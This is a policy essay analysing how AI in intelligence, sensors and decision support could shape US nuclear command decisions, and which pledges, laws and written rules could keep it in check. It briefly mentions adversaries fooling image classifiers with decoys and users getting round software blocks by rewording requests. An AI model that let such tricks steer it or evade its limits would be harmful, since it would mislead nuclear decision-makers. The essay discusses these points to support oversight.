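A strategic objective can set AI's role only if someone gets to choose that role. John Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who led the Pentagon's first operational AI program, gives good reasons to doubt that anyone will. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), he argues that forbidding a machine from launching nuclear weapons is relatively easy. He worries more that AI in conventional sensors, intelligence tools and office software will shape what leaders believe and make them too confident in those beliefs.

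### AI that arrives with the intelligence

The Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and Shanahan writes that even the fullest official descriptions leave out many of the conventional networks and sensors that feed into them. One example is Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in images and drone video. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite pictures, now runs part of it. Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025) reports that by May 2025, NGA's version had 20,000 active users and was available to every combatant command. That includes STRATCOM, though this doesn't show that anyone there uses Maven for nuclear work.

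Shanahan thinks language models may be the more immediate danger. He considers them too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions, but nuclear planners might read an assessment without knowing that a language model was used to help write it.

Intelligence agencies are adopting AI tools. Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said AI "coworkers" would help analysts "draft key judgments" and sort incoming data. He also said the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) adds that no human was involved in writing it. Neither article gives the report's subject.

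Shanahan also claims there is no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its nuclear command system. That claim is hard to reconcile with STRATCOM's statement to Congress the same year about adopting AI in the nuclear architecture. But his main argument doesn't depend on the claim, and would hold even if STRATCOM bought no AI.

The technology also spreads partly because people choose to adopt it. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe a 2022 Pentagon strategy for linking sensors and commanders across all the services. AI is central to the part called "make sense", and one of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate NC3. People chose this mainly to help commanders fight conventional wars faster, and they could make that choice without asking what a President would need to know to end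 a nuclear war.

### One image on its way to the President

Suppose a satellite photographs a forest road in North Korea during a crisis. The path in this table is invented.

| What happens | What the next reader sees | What that reader can no longer see |
|---|---|---|
| Software labels six vehicles as mobile missile launchers and scores each label 0.8 | Six boxes with scores | How often such scores are right under trees |
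| Another program puts every label above 0.7 on a shared map | Six identical icons | The scores |
| The satellite passes again and the same software labels the vehicles again | Six icons marked as confirmed | That both results could come from one mistake |
| Software turns the map into a short text | "Six launchers moving north", under a notice that a machine produced it | That the vehicles might be logging trucks |
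| An analyst drafts a judgement with AI help and cites the text | "North Korea is dispersing its missiles" | The notice |
| An official briefs the President | "North Korea may be preparing to launch" | That everything depends on one image model |

At the second step, a threshold turns each score into an icon, so nobody looking at the map has the numbers to work out how likely the labels are to be right. If each label has an 80% chance of being right and the errors are unrelated, there is only about a 26% chance that all six vehicles are launchers (0.8⁶). If the software mistakes a particular kind of logging truck for a launcher, all six labels could be wrong together.

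The President hears the word "may", but it refers to North Korea's intentions, so the President could naturally assume that there was no doubt about the launchers themselves.

Officials have publicly described most of this path. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* explains that Maven's detections go into multiple other platforms, and that an automated service will suggest to managers where to point satellites next. In 2024 NGA's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said that computer vision makes detections and "then sometimes renders automatic findings and text" (*Whitworth transcript*, 2024). There is no public evidence that a report has travelled the whole way to a nuclear conference.

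NGA puts a notice reading "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) on reports that no person has touched, according to Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'*. The notice includes whether a machine interpreted the image, distributed the report or both. Whitworth wanted commanders, the Secretary of Defense and the President to know this so that they could ask more questions. As he described it, the notice covers how much of the work a machine did but not how often that machine mistakes trucks for launchers. NGA would not release the full text, so the notice may contain more than he described.

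Human analysts can also drop uncertainty from a report, as when one writes "probable launcher" and the next leaves out "probable". But the second analyst can telephone the first and ask what the vehicle looked like. With the software, someone has to realise that nobody has checked the original image, then find it and a person qualified to read it.

### When AI changes the threat

Starting a strategy from the threat environment is also difficult because AI may change the threat. Shanahan considers it especially destabilising for states to use AI to find and continuously track each other's nuclear forces. Leaders who doubt that their mobile missiles and submarines would survive an attack have more reason to act early.

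*Deterring or Spiralling* (2025), from the Dutch research center HCSS, describes two versions of the danger. Leaders may feel in a crisis that they must use their weapons or lose them. Or they may conclude, well before any crisis, that a rival is developing tracking technology because it plans to strike first.

Small arsenals are the most vulnerable. Suppose a first strike would destroy each of a country's mobile launchers with a probability of 50%, and AI tracking raises this to 90%. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one launcher survives is:

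| Launchers | Chance that one survives without AI tracking | Chance that one survives with it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Almost 100% | 99.997% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 65% |

A country with 100 launchers could still be fairly calm, but one with ten could not, and it might build more missiles, let field commanders fire without orders, or plan to launch at the first warning. Any of these would make the United States less safe, and an American President might then face the short deadline that Williams considers unlikely. Even a large nuclear power has relatively few submarines at sea, so reliably tracking them could put it in a similar position to the country with ten launchers.

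The calculation assumes that leaders know how good the tracking is. They usually won't, and an error in their own hiding methods could expose every launcher at once. Cautious leaders are therefore likely to plan for tracking that is better than it really is.

Countries can also try to fool the software that hunts for their missiles. In 2018 experts at RAND and elsewhere told Reuters that China and Russia would very probably try this against American systems. M.I.T. students had already got a Google image classifier to identify a plastic turtle as a rifle. Decoys may restore some of a country's confidence, but they could also fill American screens with launchers that don't exist, which would be alarming if the decoys began to move.

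HCSS also examines how new technology could help a country protect its ability to retaliate. The submarine tests that Durkalec and colleagues suggest would give a state some of this protection without threatening anyone. So a government can still choose which uses to develop first, even though it can't stop other governments from choosing differently.

### What do the documents show about "left of launch"?

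"Left of launch" operations aim to disable missiles before they are fired, by cyberattack, sabotage or bombing. The name refers to a timeline of a missile attack, on which everything before firing lies to the left of the launch. The New Republic traces the first public use of the term to a 2014 memo between the heads of the Army and Navy.

Official documents show an interest in stopping missiles before launch. The U.S. Department of Defense's *MDR Fact Sheet* (2019), which summarises that year's missile defence review, includes attack operations to defeat missiles before launch "should deterrence fail". In January 2025 President Trump ordered plans for a missile shield against "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries". The order, the White House's *The Iron Dome for America*, requires the plans to cover "capabilities to defeat missile attacks prior to launch". None of these passages mentions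 AI.

The best evidence connecting AI to this mission is an older report, Reuters' *Deep in the Pentagon, a secret AI program* (2018), which drew on budget documents and more than half a dozen sources, including anonymous officials. It described several classified programs to look for signs of a coming launch and track mobile launchers, including a pilot project on North Korea. The Trump administration wanted to more than triple one program's budget to $83 million. An official said the military was already testing an early prototype, and some officials hoped parts of the work would be usable in the early 2020s. The report shows what the Pentagon wanted and was paying for, but not whether the software worked well enough to enter service.

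NGA uses the phrase "left of launch" on its website to describe ASPEN, an analysis program that is supposed to anticipate events and give advance warning. Here the phrase means knowing about a launch beforehand, not preventing it. A President could use the extra time to telephone the other government.

The New Republic's other evidence requires more guesswork. Rhombus Power, an AI company, has a $200 million Air Force contract for software that supports strategic decisions, and reportedly tracks North Korean launches for an unnamed government client. The magazine infers that Rhombus's software could serve left-of-launch operations and may have been moving in that direction for some time. It also reports that one Rhombus product made 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000, or about 78%, were accurate. That figure means little unless we know what the predictions were about, since predicting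 that a quiet base will stay quiet is much easier than predicting a launch.

The documents establish that the United States wants to be able to stop missiles before they are launched, and that parts of its government have worked on AI to find them. Using AI to choose or time a strike on nuclear missiles is a plausible next step, but there is no public proof of it. The distinction between finding missiles and targeting them may not reassure Beijing or Moscow, because software that locates a launcher for a warning report can also locate it for a bomber, and a foreign government can't observe which use Washington intends.

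General John Hyten, then head of STRATCOM, saw a danger for Washington as well. He told Reuters that without safeguards AI "could force you onto that ladder" of escalation, and that "once you're on it, then everything starts moving."

### Is fear of falling behind a strategic reason?

A rival may react badly to American AI even if that AI is never used in a nuclear system. RAND Europe's *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (29 September 2026), produced for the British Foreign Office, examines how non-nuclear command systems and the means of attacking them affect strategic stability, which it defines as a condition in which no state believes it could gain a decisive advantage through force.

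RAND finds the current balance of trends "potentially destabilising". Spreading a command system across many places can help it survive an attack, which strengthens deterrence. But opaque automation, pressure to decide faster, and reliance on commercial satellites and cloud services may outweigh that benefit. Leaders who are unsure that their command system and means of retaliation would survive may be tempted to strike first. RAND's judgement covers many trends at once and is cautiously worded, but it supports Shanahan's point that conventional technology can create nuclear danger without anyone putting AI in charge of nuclear weapons.

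Different styles of command could also lead states to misread each other, according to the study. Democracies often spread authority and insist on human oversight, while more centralised states may prefer tightly controlled, automated chains of command. If the United States connected its Pacific sensors with AI to cope with the amount of data, Chinese officers who expect such a network to feed a central strike plan might see preparation for a first strike. RAND's companion study, *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems*, adds that an ordinary AI malfunction can be hard to tell from sabotage. If China's own network then failed in a crisis, its leaders might blame Washington.

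Neither government releases much information that could correct such mistakes. Mennesson and Harjani, writing in 2025 for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, find both countries opaque about AI's role in nuclear command. China's official documents don't discuss that role, though Chinese experts debate using AI for situational awareness and missile targeting. Shanahan thinks the mere belief that a state is adding AI to nuclear command could be destabilising.

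Secrecy also encourages the argument that the United States must hurry. An NGA data officer calls adopting generative AI "imperative" because adversaries are advancing theirs, and Admiral Correll has made a similar argument. Fear of falling behind can be a good strategic reason to hurry, but anyone who gives it has to explain what the rival could do with its lead and how matching the rival would help.

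If Russia gets better software for recognising false alarms, Americans are safer, and the United States has no reason to race. If China learns to write nuclear strike plans in two minutes instead of two hours, an American President who can still retaliate the next day loses very little. If China learns to find American submarines, the threat is serious, but quieter boats or different patrols might help hide them, whereas giving STRATCOM the same software would not. The argument for matching a rival is strongest in conventional war, where slower commanders could lose a battle over Taiwan. Conventional war is also where AI is most likely to influence nuclear decisions indirectly.

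Shanahan cites the strategist Colin Gray, who argued in 1980 that rivals can remain stable through rapid technological change if competition keeps their power roughly balanced. Shanahan replies that Gray's case rests on well-understood contests such as the naval races of the late nineteenth century, while nobody yet knows how well military AI performs. This seems right, at least for now, since a navy can't count the launchers a classifier would miss the way it can count the other side's battleships.

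The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* treats AI itself as less of a concern. Based on interviews and a workshop with experts, it concludes that using AI offensively doesn't by itself raise or lower the threshold for nuclear use, and that the target, the damage and the casualties matter more. A country that lost its nuclear launchers to a bombing raid would probably not care much whether AI had found them. Before the raid, though, it might care a great deal whether AI could find them, because that would affect how many launchers it expected to survive an attack.

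### Refuse, isolate or label?

A defender of the strategy-first view can reply that governments can decline to buy this software, and they do have some power over their suppliers. Early in 2026, after Anthropic refused to relax its limits on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk and the White House told agencies to phase out its products. Anthropic challenged the move. Ellis said the CIA could not let "the whims of a single company" restrict its use of AI and was looking to use several suppliers, Government Executive reports. In this dispute, the government insisted on its right to decide what AI is for, but did not use that right to keep AI out of nuclear decisions. STRATCOM also can't refuse software that another agency has already used to write a report.

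In *Unraveling Entanglement*, a study for RAND, Snyder and Blanc (2023) conclude that even perfectly separating nuclear and conventional command systems wouldn't guarantee that a war never escalated by accident. They think leaders can manage the risks of sharing systems, and recommend finding out how command would degrade under attack and telling leaders what to expect. Separate computers also wouldn't keep out AI-written text, because an officer could still read it aloud in a nuclear conference.

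The remaining option is labels, which are easy to add and probably worth having everywhere. Shanahan wants agencies to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. He admits that AI's influence may arrive without attribution, so every summary would have to keep the disclosure with each claim, along with the original score and a link to the image. Readers will also stop noticing the labels if nearly every report has one, as may soon be the case.

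A more useful rule would apply when a report enters a nuclear discussion. Whitworth said that for tasks such as targeting and warning, a model may need to be "humble enough to accept that a human needs to double check". But software may label a vehicle for routine monitoring in March, and that label may be used for nuclear warning in April, so officers would have to order the check when the purpose changes. They could also ask what the assessment would say if it left out every AI label that no person had confirmed. If the six launchers dropped out of the assessment, the President should hear that before discussing what North Korea intends.

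### What strategy can still decide

The strategy-first view is strongest here. The people responsible for nuclear strategy can decide what evidence each nuclear decision requires, even though they can't control how the CIA drafts its reports. For example, an unverified icon on a map might justify pointing another satellite at the road, but not bombing the vehicles.

Planners can also decide what to buy for nuclear command itself, and whether to pay for AI that tracks other countries' missiles. The view that strategic objectives should set AI's role needs a correction here, because the choice of technology can change the threat environment that the view takes as given. For example, American tracking software could help push a small nuclear power into launching on warning. Planners would have to consider how an adversary is likely to respond to each tool, then repeat the procedure with that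 response included in the threat. Some tools that seemed useful at first would then look worse.

The answer will often be uncertain, since it requires predicting another government's behaviour. And a government may gain little by giving up a tool if its rival doesn't believe it has done so. Chinese planners who have read about secret American missile-hunting programs since 2018 are unlikely to take Washington's word that it has stopped.

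## What have governments promised, and what rules could keep AI in its role?

An unwritten evidence standard is easy to ignore in a crisis. Governments have written down some limits on AI, but most deal with who orders a launch. Only a few cover the reports and options that come before the order.

The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a factsheet last reviewed in July 2026, collects statements by seven nuclear-armed states: India, Pakistan and the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises. It lists none by Israel or North Korea.

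| Who and when | Key words | Does it cover the information a leader receives? |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2022 posture review | A human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the President's decisions | Yes |
| United States, 2026 report to the NPT conference | A human "in the loop" for "informing and executing the President's decisions" | Yes, but less precisely |
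| Britain, France and the United States, 2022 | "Human control and involvement" in actions critical to "informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Yes |
| Britain alone, 2022 | "Human political control of our nuclear weapons" | Not clearly |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
| China, 2025 white paper | Human beings "take the ultimate responsibility" | No |
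| Russia, 2026 report to the NPT conference | Human judgement plays "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Unclear |
| India, 2026 | "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Probably not |
| Pakistan, reply to a UN resolution on military AI | Supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | Not in this statement |

Suppose software assesses a warning, ranks the strike options and writes the briefing, and the President says yes. This would satisfy the Biden–Xi statement, because a human made the decision. The Chinese account of that meeting, which Lin quotes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, adds "instead of AI" but still covers only the decision. The arrangement would be hard to reconcile with the joint British, French and American promise, which is broader. The "Blueprint for Action" from a 2024 summit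 on military AI in South Korea repeats that promise, and Pakistan endorsed the blueprint, so Pakistan has accepted the broader wording too.

The Trump administration's 2026 version of the American promise leaves out the phrase "all actions critical to", which was in the 2022 version. The 2022 wording called for a human in every critical action, whereas one analyst who forwards a finished summary might satisfy the 2026 wording. The change may be only an abbreviation, and the Association treats the 2026 version as a reaffirmation. Both versions also cover decisions to end nuclear use, so they would apply to software used to advise a President on whether the enemy is standing down.

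Russia's statement dates only from 2026. In February 2025, *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (Saltini, 2025) still noted the lack of one. The statement is welcome but vague, and the Association had to rely on a machine translation. A "decisive" human role could mean that people check every warning, or that somebody once decided to switch on Perimeter.

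### In which loop?

In 2012 the Pentagon defined a weapon with a human "in the loop" as one that needs an operator to select and authorise specific targets. An operator who is only "on the loop" can stop the weapon but doesn't have to approve each attack. This distinction works fairly well for a missile battery, but it is hard to apply to a system that provides information.

If the software reports that missile units have dispersed but doesn't mention their yearly exercise, an officer could be in the loop by pressing "send", by reading the summary first, or by opening the reports behind it. Only an officer who opened the reports would be likely to learn of the exercise, and the American promise doesn't require anyone to open them. Lin thinks it is unclear whether "the loop" includes assessing early-warning data or making recommendations about targets.

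*Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI-nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), finds little clarity about what states mean by "human in the loop" or "meaningful human control". In its December 2024 comment on the UN resolution, Russia opposed putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law doesn't define the term. That position suits a government that wants to keep its options open, but Russia is right about the lack of a definition. Lin argues, however, that even an undefined "meaningful" makes people ask what the human is supposed to do.

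In *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations*, the Arms Control Association calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but "woefully insufficient". That seems a fair description of the promises so far, though American officials could at least base a rule on the word "informing".

### What has Congress written?

In its defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise "the integrity of nuclear safeguards". These include "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" and checks that messages from command authorities are genuine, according to the longer quotation in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025).

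Congress's passage covers execution, which begins after the President has chosen, so it leaves out "informing", the part of the posture review's promise that matters most for decision support. The passage does apply to the AI message routing that Neuman wants, because software that picks a route must not weaken the crews' check on an order.

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026 has a subtitle on AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count nearly two dozen AI provisions. Many are meant to speed up adoption, but others require the Pentagon to write standards and frameworks for its own use of AI. It is unclear how far these will apply to nuclear command.

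The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to go further in the act for fiscal 2027. Its June draft would bar AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). This would probably rule out the automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin proposed, although they could argue that the President had made the decision in advance. That argument would work less well against the 2025 policy, which also calls for human actions in carrying out the order. Lowther and McGiffin's manual mode, in which software matches a response to the attack and shows it to the President, seems compatible with both the draft and the policy.

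The draft does not stop the military from using AI for nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed to ban in a separate bill. A ban on all AI software for nuclear targeting would keep a language model from drafting strike plans. Depending on its wording, it might also prohibit a program that warns planners when a strike would kill the only people able to order a ceasefire.

Some of the committee's less dramatic provisions could be more useful. Systems would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. Investigators could use these to trace a bad recommendation to its source. But the committee wrote these rules for autonomous weapons and military AI, so they probably wouldn't cover a CIA report drafted by software.

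None of this was law by mid-November 2026. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* reports that the House barely passed its version in July, while Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version in protest at the war with Iran. The House committee's version had left more to the Pentagon's discretion. On 17 November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* still listed the act as unfinished business for Congress, with Democrats about to take control of both chambers.

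The administration can change its own rules more quickly. On 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons, and the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026) reports a 90-day deadline. In January, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth had told the department to make AI vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models. If no law limits the use of AI to inform nuclear decisions, a vendor that accepts those terms also accepts that use.

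### Lin's six conditions

A state can also restrain itself without waiting for a law or a treaty. Lin's six conditions for lower-risk AI could guide it, and the table applies them to four uses. Lin supplies some of the answers, such as that maintenance has low stakes. The rest are judgements, and a few could reasonably be answered differently.

| Lin's condition | Predictive maintenance | Missile-track classification | Intelligence summaries | Strike recommendations |
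|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes do little harm | Usually | No | On a quiet day | No |
| Businesses do something similar | Yes | Partly, since object recognition is common | Yes, very widely | Hardly |
| People have time to review the output | Days | A minute or two | Hours in a regional war, almost none in a mass attack | Months in peacetime, little in a crisis |
| There is a clear right answer | Yes, a technician can inspect the part | For test launches, but rarely for an attack | For single facts, but not for what to leave out | For a weapon's range, but not for the enemy's reaction |
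| The system works without the AI | Yes, on a fixed schedule | Yes, if officers keep direct lines to the sensors | Only while analysts still read the originals | Yes, from the prepared options |
| Someone can limit the harm if it fails | Yes, with spare parts | Partly, with a second sensor | Partly, if someone notices in time | Not after a launch |

Predictive maintenance does well, as Lin expects, but if a model passes a faulty radio on an E-4B, the error might do no harm for years and then leave a President out of contact during a war. For such equipment, crews could keep replacing parts on the old schedule and let the AI add inspections but not cancel any.

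Missile-track classification fails the stakes criterion and does badly on the time criterion. Engineers can't do much about either, but they can keep the direct lines to the sensors.

Intelligence summaries probably score too high in the table. Their best score is for commercial use, but Lin warns that civilian experience doesn't always carry over to military needs. A company can usually recover from a bad meeting summary by holding another meeting. Wide commercial use is also why language models are reaching intelligence agencies so quickly. Analysts may lose the ability to work without AI summaries, since they will get worse at reading original reports if they stop doing it. The Senate draft would have the Pentagon study how AI affects "essential warfighter skills".

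The answers for strike recommendations depend on when planners use the software. Lin contrasts target selection before a war, when people can evaluate each suggestion, with selection in real time, when they can't. An approval for "strike-planning software" that didn't mention timing would cover both uses.

Lin also suggests using AI to help screen the people who work with nuclear weapons, which the CSIS debaters did not discuss. The Pentagon continuously evaluates these people for signs of trouble, such as debts, heavy drinking or criminal conduct. AI could search the incoming records and flag cases for a human to review. This use meets most of Lin's conditions. Most of the flags would probably be false, because few of these people are a danger, but an investigator would have time to check them and could return a wrongly suspected officer to duty.

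### Who would judge a proposal?

In February 2025, the Federation of American Scientists held an unclassified workshop for 30 people from government, universities, think tanks and funders. The participants knew of no process or metrics for judging a proposal to put AI into nuclear command, and no agreed American guidance for comparing AI with other changes, such as a new doctrine, that might achieve as much with less risk. A secret process could have existed, though some participants worked for the executive branch and might have known of it.

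In *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, the Federation proposes that STRATCOM, two Pentagon policy offices, the research agency DARPA and the agency that maintains the warheads write such a framework together. STRATCOM and the Pentagon's chief AI office would then apply it. They would measure how often a model invents false information, using data like those it would process in service, some of which might be highly secret. Teams would attack the model to see how it and its operators responded. The framework would also include tests of the software with operators who were tired, distracted or under pressure.

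This would be much better than having no process, but it has weaknesses. STRATCOM would help judge tools that its own commanders have been asking for. An independent tester could help, but the Pentagon office that the Senate draft would put in charge of testing faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. The plan calls for stricter oversight where a failure could lead to escalation, but sets no limit on errors. It also covers only AI that someone proposes to add to the nuclear system, so it could miss an AI-written paragraph that arrives from another agency.

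The frameworks Congress ordered in the 2026 act may fill part of the gap, but a general test of military AI couldn't settle how many false alarms are tolerable for a particular nuclear decision.

The Nuclear Weapons Council, made up of five senior Pentagon officials and the head of the warhead agency, could bring the two questions together. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Congress Ups Nuclear Arms Spending, Tightens Oversight*, reports that the 2026 act made the Council responsible for "developing options for adjusting the deterrence posture" and let it review the armed services' plans and budgets every year. The same officials can now consider both what the forces are for and what the services want to buy. The Federation thinks they need more expertise in AI and wants DARPA and the chief AI office to join. The Council can create its own subcommittees, so it could bring them in without waiting for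 Congress.

Workshop participants thought much of the American command system was too old to run modern AI, so officials still have time to set conditions before newer equipment arrives.

### Can anyone check the promises?

Lin doubts that nuclear powers will agree on limits to AI, mainly because nobody could verify them. During the Cold War, satellites could observe missile silos, submarines under construction and test flights. AI work takes place indoors, and most of it is civilian. An inspector would have to examine the code running on a particular computer, and a government could fairly easily disguise what the code was for. (It could also install something else after the inspector had gone home.)

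A promise of human control is no easier to verify. An inspector might confirm that an officer sits between the warning computer and the leadership, but not that the officer ever disagrees with the computer. Saltini makes the same point about declarations that humans will have the final say. Some participants in the Federation's workshop worried that states would assume the worst about a rival, for example that it had connected its warning system to an automatic launch.

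Lin's argument is strongest for software that finds submarines or mobile launchers. Such software threatens the other side, so each government would want proof that its rival had also given it up. But an American rule that lets NORAD's officers compare their warning display with the original sensor data would be worth having even if Russia couldn't verify it, because it would make the United States less likely to start a war by mistake, whatever Russia does.

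Auditors in Washington with the right clearances could verify it, though, by reading an AI tool's contract, watching an exercise and examining the logs. GAO audited NORAD's warning computers in the 1980s and found the test data that had caused a false alarm. The Federation's workshop report recommends turning human control into technical requirements, training and doctrine, which auditors can check. For instance, a contract could make payment conditional on a summary tool linking every claim to its source, and a training plan could require officers to work without the tool in one of every four exercises.

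Rules to keep AI in its role depend on a government that accepts oversight. The War on the Rocks article, which argues for a stronger Congress, claims that the administration has refused outright to follow some directions in recent defence law. A future President could also drop a rule that exists only as Pentagon policy. Technical requirements are harder to drop quickly because engineers have built them into the equipment.

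Talks with rivals could still help, even without inspections. The Federation suggests starting with shared terminology and modest confidence-building steps. In July 2026, the Arms Control Association found no active discussions between the major nuclear powers about how to put the human-in-the-loop principle into practice. The United States and China announced an AI dialogue that September. U.S. officials could use it to ask whether "the decision to use nuclear weapons" includes the warning on which a leader bases that decision. If Chinese officials said it did not, U.S. officials would have a better idea of how far to rely on the 2024 statement.

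### What a written rule would contain

A rule tied to strategic objectives would approve a particular use of AI, because the same model can be harmless in one job and dangerous in another. The following example, with invented numbers, shows what such a rule might look like for software that sorts reports after a single nuclear explosion in a regional war.

| What the rule states | Example |
|---|---|
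| Objective and decision | Help the President decide whether and how to respond without setting off a larger war |
| Question the software may answer | Which reports bear on who authorised the explosion, and which of them share a source? |
| Uses it excludes | Missile warning, forecasts of the enemy's response, choice of targets |
| Time needed for checking | Two hours; with less time, staff brief from the original reports |
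| Errors allowed | Misses no more than 1 in 100 essential reports, and never merges disagreements into one number |
| What a person must do | A named analyst opens the reports behind each claim before it enters a nuclear conference |
| Working without it | Staff do the same job by hand in one exercise in four |
| Alternatives considered | More analysts, or better links to allied intelligence services |
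| When approval ends | After new presidential guidance, a major change to the model, or a serious near miss |

To fill in the table, officials would have to make choices that they can avoid when they promise only a "human in the loop." For example, someone would have to decide that missing 1 essential report in 100 was acceptable, and sign that decision.

Testers could realistically check that figure, whereas a comparable test of a warning sensor would take decades of operation. To be 95% confident that the software missed no more than 1 in 100, they would need to see it handle 299 essential reports without missing any (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495). Ten exercises with 30 such reports each would provide enough, though they would give somewhat less assurance than the calculation suggests because the reports within one exercise resemble each other. The specialists who mark the essential reports may also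 disagree, and the testers should record where they do.

The line on excluded uses is probably the most important and the hardest to enforce. In a real crisis, if the software had worked well for two days and the President wanted to know what Russia would do next, someone would be tempted to ask it. Engineers could block some of these questions, but a determined user can often get around the blocks by rewording the request. Commanders would have to make clear beforehand that officers must not bring the software's answers to a nuclear conference.

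These rules would not bind the President, who may consult anyone or use a chatbot on a phone, but they could require the officers and advisers on the call to tell the President which parts of the briefing no person had checked.
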